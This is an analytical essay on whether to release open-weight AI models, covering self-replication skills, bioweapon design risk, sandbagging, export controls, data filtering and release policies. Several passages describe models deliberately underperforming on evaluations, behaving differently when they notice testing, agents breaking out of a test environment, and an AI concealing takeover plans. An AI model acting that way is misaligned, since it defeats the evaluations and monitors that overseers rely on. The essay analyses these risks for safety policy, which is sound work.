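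No one seems to have published an estimate of how much any open model speeds up AI research. Most people who downloaded an open model wouldn't have the chips to run thousands of experiments, so the benefit would go mainly to other AI companies and governments. Still, a developer planning a release in 2027 can no longer assume its model is safely below Greenblatt's limit.

### Models that can copy themselves

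Greenblatt's second limit is the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. AISI tests the skills involved on simplified tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two were best at getting money and computing power and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model has to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

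Suppose a model must complete four steps to copy itself, with an independent 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all four about 13% of the time. One of AISI's steps is obtaining the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is published. With that step certain, the chance of completing all four rises to about 22%. A person could also tell an open model to copy itself, so the danger doesn't depend on the model deciding to do so.

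Computing costs are an obstacle. At $3 per chip per hour, a copy of Kimi K3 would have to earn or steal about $138,000 worth of computing a month, and someone would probably notice. A smaller model would be harder to detect but less capable. AISI's published results are more than a year old, and the best open models are now more capable overall than the closed models it tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into a real company, but that doesn't show that newer models could keep copies running for months while people tried to shut them down. Models probably haven't reached this limit yet, but the public evidence is too old to show how close they are.

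### Models that help design new weapons

The third limit is substantial help with designing new biological weapons, rather than helping an amateur make a known one. Greenblatt is less certain about this limit than about the one for AI research. If defences don't improve first, passing this limit would raise expected deaths well above 100,000 a year, so the break-even reduction in later risk would also be larger. At a million deaths a year, that reduction would be 0.0125 percentage points.

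AISI reports that by 2025 models could find the genetic sequences needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. They still made mistakes in the whole design, such as joining sequences in the wrong order. AI agents have since become more useful to experts, but nobody has published a test showing that a model can do most of the work of designing a new pathogen. Since we don't know when closed models will be able to do this, we can't use the lag between closed and open models to estimate when open models will. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, so an open model that could design pathogens might do it for anyone who asked.

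### Models that hide what they can do

All three limits depend on tests, and a model that sandbags, meaning it does badly on purpose, would defeat them. AISI has shown that models can do this when told to, and even open models several generations behind the frontier could do it subtly. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models reasoning about sandbagging and found none. If the search had caught every case, this would put the true rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But the automated monitor could only detect models that wrote down their intentions, and in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

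AISI found that detectors trained on small models' internal activity could spot sandbagging on both easy and hard tasks. On a larger model doing a more complicated task, both these detectors and monitors that read the model's output were less accurate, perhaps because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from genuine mistakes.

Alexander counts on closed models to give about six months' warning, if the big companies have them under control. Their lead also offers a way to catch a sandbagging model. If an open model matches a closed one in general ability but is much worse at copying itself, its developer should be suspicious. But a low score may have an innocent explanation. Kimi K3, for instance, was weak at hacking, possibly because of how Moonshot trained it.

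The warning also fails if the closed models are sandbagging too. Bostrom observes that similar AI systems may share the same flaw, and openness makes it easier for developers to build on the same code and methods. Even an accurate warning may come too late. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later, which is nearly all of a four-month lag.

Kimi K3 got an outside test before release, but some open models may not. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't cover open ones so far.

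## Whether to oppose releases now

Someone who concludes that a release does more harm than good still has to decide whether to campaign against it. Greenblatt counts lobbying politicians, organising employees of AI companies, writing op-eds and running a social media campaign as campaigning, but not telling people that a release is a bad idea. A campaign makes sense only if it has a reasonable chance of changing what developers publish and the same effort wouldn't achieve more elsewhere.

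A release can be harmful and still not be worth opposing if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release would cause 10,000 deaths a year and a campaign has a 5% chance of stopping it. The campaign would save 500 lives a year in expectation, but only 125 in total if a rival would publish an equal model three months later. If the same people instead campaigned for stricter screening of DNA orders, with a 2% chance of success, and screening would save 20,000 lives a year, they would save 400 lives a year in expectation. Someone can also think a release does good on balance and still press its developer to keep a promise about testing.

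### The case for setting a precedent early

Some people want to oppose releases before they become very dangerous, so that a rule already exists when they do. The best reason is that passing a law takes much longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, open models match it in four months, and a law takes two years. Developers could legally publish such models for 20 months, and the law could not recall any of them. To have the law in time, campaigners would have to start 20 months before the closed model showed the ability, when the danger was only a forecast.

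Openness also becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Each year, more companies build products on open models, as Revolut has, and they will lobby for the releases to continue. A developer gives up little by accepting a limit on models it can't build yet, but it will resist much harder once it has paid to train such a model and customers are waiting for the weights. On this view, opposing fairly harmless releases is worthwhile because it establishes that developers have to justify publishing weights.

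Greenblatt doesn't find this persuasive. He thinks releases at the level he discusses are probably good on balance, so campaigners who share his view would be starting a big fight over a demand they don't fully believe in. Open models are also popular with important groups, and he questions the value of winning. He isn't sure that campaigning against open weights is ever productive. He guesses that large companies and governments mostly won't want to publish models once they can greatly speed up AI research or survive on their own. But he acknowledges that they may underestimate a model, or that a company may profit from giving one away because it sells something people need to run it.

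Greenblatt is right to object to demands that campaigners only half believe in, because campaigners who exaggerate the harm of a release will lose trust when people notice. But this objection doesn't apply to someone who sincerely thinks these releases are harmful. That person can still make the precedent argument, and Greenblatt's only remaining reply is his guess that developers will stop by themselves.

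A commenter on his post gave another reason to speak early: people who call a release a terrible idea in advance will have credibility after something goes wrong. Greenblatt partly agrees. He likes public predictions and sympathises with people who say they find a release unacceptably dangerous. People can make predictions without campaigning against a release, but the predictions have to be specific enough to turn out wrong. Someone who correctly predicts that criminals will use an open model to shut down a hospital by the end of 2027 can gain much more credibility than someone who gives a general warning about misuse.

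He also supports pressing companies to follow their published safety policies and to be honest about what their models can do. If a company wants to weaken a commitment, it should argue for the change in public and discuss the real downsides. This pressure is politically easier because even supporters of open weights find it hard to defend a broken promise.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

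Alexander also advises against a campaign, but his reason is a general view of how politics works. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic action once the first damage is done. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. He concludes that campaigning in advance uses up a lot of goodwill and usually fails, so he would do it only for dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

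AI takeover qualifies, because an AI that planned to seize power would try to hide this until it was confident of winning, and because the research needed to prevent it could take years. Hacking doesn't qualify, because Alexander expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage and some lawsuits, followed by a ban on open models long before society is in danger. He thinks bioterrorism would also start small. He wants people worried about AI catastrophe to publish an honest prediction and take no action against open weights. They could still support good policies that happen to hurt open models, as long as they admitted the side effect. He says most AI safety organisations are already quietly neutral.

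The best counterargument, which Alexander acknowledges, is that AI may improve too fast for a small biological attack to come first. How likely that is depends on how often people attempt attacks and how long AI takes to go from slightly helpful to extremely helpful. The table gives the chance of at least one attempt in that period, assuming attempts occur at random.

| Serious attempts | If the period lasts one year | If it lasts three years |
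|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 18% | 45% |
| One every two years | 39% | 78% |
| Two a year | 86% | over 99% |

If serious attempts are as rare as one every five years, Alexander's warning probably won't come. An attempt would serve as a warning only if investigators found out that the attacker used AI, which is harder with an open model. If they recognised AI's role half the time, the 45% in the table would fall to 26%. More frequent attempts, which Alexander expects, would make a warning more likely.

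He also expects hacking to alarm governments first, but events in 2026 only partly support this. The October campaign that used DeepSeek's model against more than 200 organisations was a very clear warning. The FBI issued a notice, but no American restriction on open models seems to have followed by early December.

The US government did act quickly against closed models, which supports Alexander's belief that governments can move fast. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic and the White House disagreed in the summer about how serious a security vulnerability was, and that the resulting export controls forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. But the controls worked because Anthropic could switch its models off, which DeepSeek can't do with copies people have already downloaded.

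Alexander's advice is therefore sound for hacking, where most of the damage is financial and defenders can recover, but much riskier for biology. Even there, the lack of a warning doesn't make campaigning against open weights the best response. DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment also have to be in place before the first attack, and they have far fewer powerful opponents.

### The July 2026 letter

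The power of those opponents became clearer on 24 July 2026, when companies published an open letter against restrictions on open models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. CrowdStrike, which later exposed the DeepSeek campaign, also signed. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

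The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the US government to give researchers and startups more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique.

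They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would rule out acting on a forecast. In effect, the industry is asking for the sequence Alexander predicts, in which rules come after harm. The only misuse they discuss is cyberattack, and they omit biological weapons, the hardest case for their claim that defenders benefit as much as attackers.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that didn't sign the letter. In a statement three days later, Amodei denied wanting a ban and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do little against hostile governments or criminals. Axios still described Anthropic as isolated. Not signing was only one cause of this, since the company had also fought with the Pentagon over military use of its models and supported state AI laws that its competitors disliked. A company valued at $965 billion can withstand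 isolation, but a small nonprofit that needs allies for other causes may not be able to.

The number of signatures probably overstates how hard these companies would fight. Signing takes almost no effort, and the letter opposes broad restrictions, so a signature is weak evidence that a company would resist a narrow rule for the most dangerous models. Google and OpenAI in particular earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

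Other demands drew much more support that summer. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki among them. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the open-weights letter. The request was mild, but people whose employers disagreed about open weights supported it. This supports Greenblatt's view that people worried about takeover have better things to campaign for than opposing open-weight releases.

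### Whether developers are holding back

Greenblatt's other reason for not opposing releases was that developers would probably stop publishing dangerous models voluntarily. In late 2026 several Chinese companies became more cautious, though for different reasons.

Alibaba went furthest when it launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept the weights private, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Safety was probably not the main reason. Alibaba had already removed data meant to improve attack skills and added training against CBRN misuse. It also said its internal tests found no evidence that the model would significantly help users with dangerous tasks (Kiến Thức, *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*). If Alibaba believes those results, it had little reason to fear publishing the weights.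 The model also scored only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

Commercial motives explain the decision better. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, and hosting companies could undercut those prices if the weights were public. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba is building its own chips, plans 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and will soon make smaller versions of the model available. Publishing only the smaller versions keeps developers using Qwen without giving away Alibaba's best model.

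Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' hacking skills but did not abandon open weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, a developer several months behind could meet this aim without changing anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's own hacking test, so the filtering slowed the advance of open models but probably didn't stop it.

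At the launch, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until the weights appeared. Outsiders can now test the published model. To measure how much skill the filtering removed, they would also need the unfiltered version, but publishing it would release the skill that the filtering was meant to remove.

According to *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista), Tencent trained its Hy4 model to find and fix software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Companies legitimately test their own systems this way, so the omission probably made the model less useful to some customers, which is modest evidence that Tencent's concern about safety is real. At the launch on 4 November, Tencent (2026) said it would publish the weights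 and safety documentation within days.

That month, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm", Ding and Anderson report. Inc. Russia reports that he still favours a mix of open and closed models, and that Tencent deliberately kept Hy4 from turning its knowledge of biology into practical laboratory instructions. Tencent also had a reputation to repair, having admitted in October that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended.

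Ding and Anderson present these measures as a response to the export controls that China proposed on 16 October. That is probably not the full explanation, because Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the proposal and Tencent launched Hy4 after 19 days, which left very little time to choose new training data and retrain a large model. Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. However, the companies may have known what officials were planning. Concern about misuse and the expectation of regulation probably both contributed, and removing hacking data is an easy way to respond to either.

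This caution is not yet typical. According to Kiến Thức, the research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31.

Greenblatt's prediction also concerns more dangerous models than these, and it has to hold for every developer that can build one. If six companies could publish such a model and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, there would be a 26% chance that all six held back. At 95% each, the chance would be 74%. A government rule would change this calculation because it could bind all the companies in one country at once.

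### China's draft export controls

China is now considering such a rule. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and modifying malware, and would require a licence to export the weights of powerful general models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three thresholds.

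| Threshold | Chinese models in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations of training compute | None; the largest used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| World-leading, meaning in the top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on which rankings officials use |

Reports differ on which models the size threshold covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes it as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. If the final rule includes that condition, it will cover fewer models.

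The draft would not end open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source projects, which would let companies export them after registration, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that selling online access would mostly stay outside the controls. Qwen4-Max is above the parameter threshold, so keeping it closed also spared Alibaba possible licensing trouble. But Moonshot published a larger model while the draft was open for comment, which suggests that the proposal alone didn't force Alibaba's decision.

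The ministry's stated reason is safety. Its spokesperson said non-state actors could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure and military systems. That reason fits the malware ban well but the licences less well, because they depend on a model's size and rank rather than tests of what it can do. ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Charles Li, the chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber skills as strategic assets. The same list includes solar technology and gene therapy, where China also has an advantage to protect.

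The licences would leave a large gap in defences against misuse. DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated the ARTEX installations that the FBI examined, and a threshold of 2 trillion parameters would miss them unless officials counted them among the world's most used. Developers could also design models slightly below the limit. However, the draft shows that a government can act much faster than the two years assumed in the precedent argument. The ministries allowed one month for comments and required companies to register exports immediately, although the rest of the proposal was still a draft in mid-November.

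Campaigners in the United States or Europe can do little to influence the final version, which will matter more than anything they win at home because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. An American law would mainly bind American developers, whose open models are usually weaker. But opposition would have a real chance of preventing harm if a leading American company planned to publish a frontier model, because no rival would be about to release an equal one, the weights could reveal methods that competitors lack, and the company would have to answer to American politicians, employees and customers.

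## Choosing a release policy

Besides publishing a strong model's weights or keeping them private, a developer can publish only if the model passes a test, wait until defenders have prepared, remove dangerous knowledge from the model, publish a smaller version, or give access only to vetted researchers. Governments can require some of these measures and can also ban particular models. The options differ in how much misuse they prevent and how much safety research they preserve, and an option that reduces biological misuse may do little about hacking.

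### Testing against a stated threshold

A test prevents misuse only if a bad result stops the release. The developer should say in advance which results would stop it, because once it has paid for training it has a strong reason to excuse a bad score. Testing preserves nearly all of the research benefit, since researchers still get the full weights of every model that passes.

The main risk is that a dangerous model passes its safety test by mistake. Suppose a test catches 80% of the models that are too dangerous to publish, and three such models come up for release in a year. The chance that at least one passes is 49%, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Casper and colleagues say testers must therefore try altering the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Biological misuse is harder to test for than hacking, because only slow laboratory trials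 show what a novice can do with a model's help.

Developers also don't share a threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two models from May 2025. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible CBRN risk, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure biological skill, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But one company's caution achieves little if another can publish a similar model without the same checks.

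In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposes to solve this by making tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model reliably does what people intend). He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also says testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

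The statement doesn't include a threshold or a consequence for models that fail. Applying the same tests to open and closed models would also affect open developers more. If a model is dangerous only without safeguards, a closed developer can add filters and sell it, but an open developer can't rely on filters that users can remove. This unequal effect reflects a real difference in risk, though it also benefits a company that sells closed models.

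### Waiting until defenders have prepared

A developer can first offer a model through its own service, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment. Safety researchers have to wait for the weights, but they can study most of their questions with older models.

For hacking risks, it makes more sense to delay release until enough vulnerable systems have been repaired than to wait for a fixed period. Suppose the developer wants organisations to repair 80% of these systems before it releases the weights. If they repair 25% of the remaining systems each month, this takes just under six months. At 10% a month it takes about 15 months, and at 2% it takes more than six years. A standard six-month delay would be about right at the 25% rate, but at 2% it would leave about 89% of the systems unrepaired.

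Delaying the release of weights fails if defenders can't use the model in the meantime, or if a rival publishes an equally capable one first. It also does little against biological misuse, because most defences there take years to build. There, delay is worthwhile mainly when a specific defence is about to arrive, such as a law requiring checks on DNA orders.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough public test of data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, to find out whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would be hard to teach that subject later.

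The researchers made a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a small model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

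The filtered models did no better than chance on threat-related biology in the harder of two question formats. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a trained model processes a subject. Circuit breaking leaves knowledge of the subject in the model but makes that knowledge hard to use.

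| Attack | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on threat-related biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Protection quickly failed |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Retraining and supplying the passage | Answered well | Answered well |

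Filtering resisted retraining more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. But the attack, which used 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. At $3 per chip per hour, that is roughly $100, and retraining even a model 100 times as large might cost only around $10,000.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be the larger obstacle. The comparatively harmless dataset they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. These requirements would probably stop most amateurs, but a state with its own scientists could pay for such a dataset.

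In the third attack in the table, a user supplies the missing material at run time. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well once they had the right summary. Someone could therefore give a filtered model a search tool and recover part of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could also read the search results directly, which limits how much the model adds. The model might still help by explaining material that a novice wouldn't understand. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against several attacks, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

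These results may not carry over to frontier models. The models in the study were far smaller, performed worse than other open models of their size, and answered multiple-choice questions instead of guiding anyone through laboratory work. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering has proved reversible in some models trained on biological data, although those models' abilities remain modest.

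Filtering is still the best option for a developer that wants to publish a large model with some biological risk. It preserves nearly all safety research, since few studies of deception or misalignment require virology. It is less promising for hacking, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The developer also has to decide before training, because removing knowledge from a finished model is much less effective.

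### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering virology out of a model's training data makes the model less useful to biologists, and training a second model for them would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a possible alternative that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The developer adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. During training, the virology module learns from all the virology material, while the rest of the model learns from only some of it. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

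The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a subject's module removed that skill about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The developer could keep or delete each of the four modules, so one training run produced 16 possible versions. A company could publish the version without virology and offer the complete one to vetted laboratories. Amodei cites this work as a possible way to make open models safer.

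The method is far from ready for that. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text instead of how well they did useful tasks. They also don't yet know how to train such a model to follow instructions. Their test of deliberate retraining used about 0.5 million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used.

Larger models lost more of the removed skill relative to a fully trained model of the same size, but they were still better at it than smaller models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also says that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

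*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for developers who discover a danger only after training. They would move the dangerous knowledge into new parts of the finished model, then remove those parts before publishing it. If the removal withstood serious retraining, developers would no longer have to decide what to exclude before training, which is the main practical drawback of filtering.

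### Publishing a smaller model

A developer can keep its largest model private and publish a smaller one, as suggested by the commenter who doubted the research value of large models. This reduces biological risk until small models become dangerous too.

It may do little to reduce hacking, though. DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated the ARTEX installations that the FBI examined, and a smaller model is easier to run without a hosting company that might notice misuse.

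Publishing only small models also gives up the research that benefits most from a new large release, such as work on effects that appear reliably only in large models. And the protection is temporary, because small models soon catch up with older frontier models.

### Vetted access and a tiered scheme

Structured access prevents more misuse than any other option that still supports research on large models, but it helps only the researchers the developer admits. Özcan and colleagues combine it with open release in a tiered scheme that lets a developer publish more of a model as it provides stronger evidence that the model is safe.

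Most models would remain open under their scheme. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as scientists now apply to use the genetic and health data in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights. The authors accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

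Letting vetted researchers download weights is much riskier than letting them work on the developer's machines. Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 18% with 20 laboratories and 87% with 200, and a single leak has much the same effect as publishing the model. For models close to the threshold, a developer should therefore limit downloads to a few laboratories or have researchers work on its own machines.

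The scheme's biggest weakness is its lack of agreed thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. In a later article, Özcan and colleagues add that the agencies already responsible for these fields should exchange intelligence with the institutes. This is sensible, but until the institutes agree on thresholds, two developers could follow the scheme and make opposite decisions about the same model.

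### Banning named models

A government can forbid companies to use or distribute a particular model, but this prevents little misuse if the weights are already public, because criminals and foreign spies won't obey. A ban could make American hosting companies stop offering a very large model, though attackers could rent chips elsewhere or use a smaller model.

A ban could seriously hinder research. The largest open models in the safety studies described earlier, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and several Qwen models, are Chinese. Unless the ban exempted researchers, American laboratories would lose the models best suited to studying effects that depend on model size.

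JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues against bans in an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. He also cites a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded said they used open models in their products. He wants the government to punish harmful conduct, such as using fraudulent accounts to copy a closed model. He says it can also refuse to buy certain models without banning them for everyone.

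The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and says that government restrictions are currently a greater danger than the security risks of open models. It argues that these models lower costs, support competition and make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. It wrongly attributes an attack on Hugging Face to Claude instead of OpenAI's agents, but its argument doesn't depend on this.

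Both pieces are persuasive against broad bans on Chinese models, which would mostly burden lawful users. Neither discusses biological weapons, where punishing conduct is much less adequate. A theft victim may recover some of the money after a prosecution, but a conviction after a pandemic wouldn't help the people who had died. The arguments against banning models that are already public are therefore weaker when applied to stopping a dangerous model before anyone can download it.

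### Greenblatt's minimum and DNA screening

Greenblatt thinks open releases near the biological threshold are probably good on balance, but he says in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that companies making them should at least filter virology out of the training data and publicly support better screening of DNA orders. They should also run high-quality tests of biological risk that independent experts can examine and criticise in public. He believes the benefits of these measures easily outweigh the burden on companies, given how many people a pandemic could kill.

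In DNA screening, a company that makes DNA to order checks whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening protects against people who use any AI model or none, and it still works after a developer has published a model's weights.

Screening can save more lives than withholding a model because it also stops attackers who don't need the model. In the earlier example, would-be attackers cause 60,000 expected deaths a year without the model, and releasing it adds 30,000. Withholding the model would prevent those 30,000 deaths, while screening that stopped half of all attempts would prevent 45,000 of the 90,000 total. Screening would only have to stop a third of attempts to save as many lives as withholding.

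Screening depends on every supplier taking part, and it can't stop an attack that doesn't need made-to-order DNA. Asking a developer only to support screening publicly is also a light demand. A stricter version of Greenblatt's minimum would require the developer to delay publication until screening was mandatory, at least when its test results were close to the threshold.

### The law in the United States

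In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models for risks but to "refrain from immediately restricting the wide availability of open model weights", as quoted by Longterm Wiki. An order by President Biden had required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework for open-weight models.

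In 2026 the US government restricted closed models first. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam argues that export controls can also reduce the risks of open models, but only if the government applies them at points it can control.

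An executive order that year also set up a process for the government to see certain powerful models before anyone else, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The threshold for these models is classified. Participation is voluntary, so the order doesn't prevent a developer from publishing weights.

The government then considered restricting Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing The New York Times, reports that in July the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Amodei has denied that Anthropic wants a ban, but the company may still have sought narrower restrictions. As of early December, the federal government does not seem to have banned any specific open model.

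The government has instead tightened controls on computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could make it harder for Chinese developers to train the next generation of open models, but it doesn't affect the weights people already have.

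### The law in the European Union

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. By ChinaTalk's estimate, training the largest Chinese model as of October 2026 took about twice that amount.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model, because an open model is hard to monitor after release.

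The EU AI Act sets no threshold for how much biological capability is too much for an open release. It allows the European Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The Act therefore offers the most protection before release, and only if the developer assesses the model honestly and the Commission checks that assessment in time.

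### A worked decision

Suppose a developer is about to train a large model. Tests on an early version suggest a 30% chance that the finished model will substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, which no existing open model does. The model is worse at hacking than several open models. The numbers below are illustrative, but Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year and the value of 8,000 lives per safety study come from earlier estimates.

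- **Biology:** a 30% chance of adding 100,000 deaths a year gives an expected toll of 30,000.
- **Hacking:** the model adds at most $1 billion of damage a year, equivalent to 100 to 1,000 lives. This is small enough to leave out at first.
- **Research:** the full weights make six additional studies possible, worth 48,000 lives.
- **Other long-run effects:** these start at zero because even their direction is uncertain.

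The developer expects filtering to remove 80% of the biological harm without preventing any of the six studies. A smaller model would have a 5% chance of being dangerous but would support only one of the studies. Structured access on the developer's own machines would support three and add no deaths. A six-month delay would halve both the harm and the benefit in the first year, because biological defences wouldn't improve much in that time.

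| Option | Deaths in the first year | Lives saved by research | Net lives saved | Net if each study is worth 800 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 30,000 | 48,000 | 18,000 | −25,200 |
| Six-month delay | 15,000 | 24,000 | 9,000 | −12,600 |
| Smaller model | 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | −4,200 |
| Filtered release | 6,000 | 48,000 | 42,000 | −1,200 |
| Structured access | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
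| No access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filtered release is best if each study saves 8,000 lives, and structured access is best if each saves 800. The choice changes at 2,000 lives per study, which corresponds to the whole safety field lowering Greenblatt's later risk by 0.25% a year. The developer needs less certainty about the filter, because at 8,000 lives per study the filtered release still beats structured access as long as the filter removes more than 20% of the biological harm.

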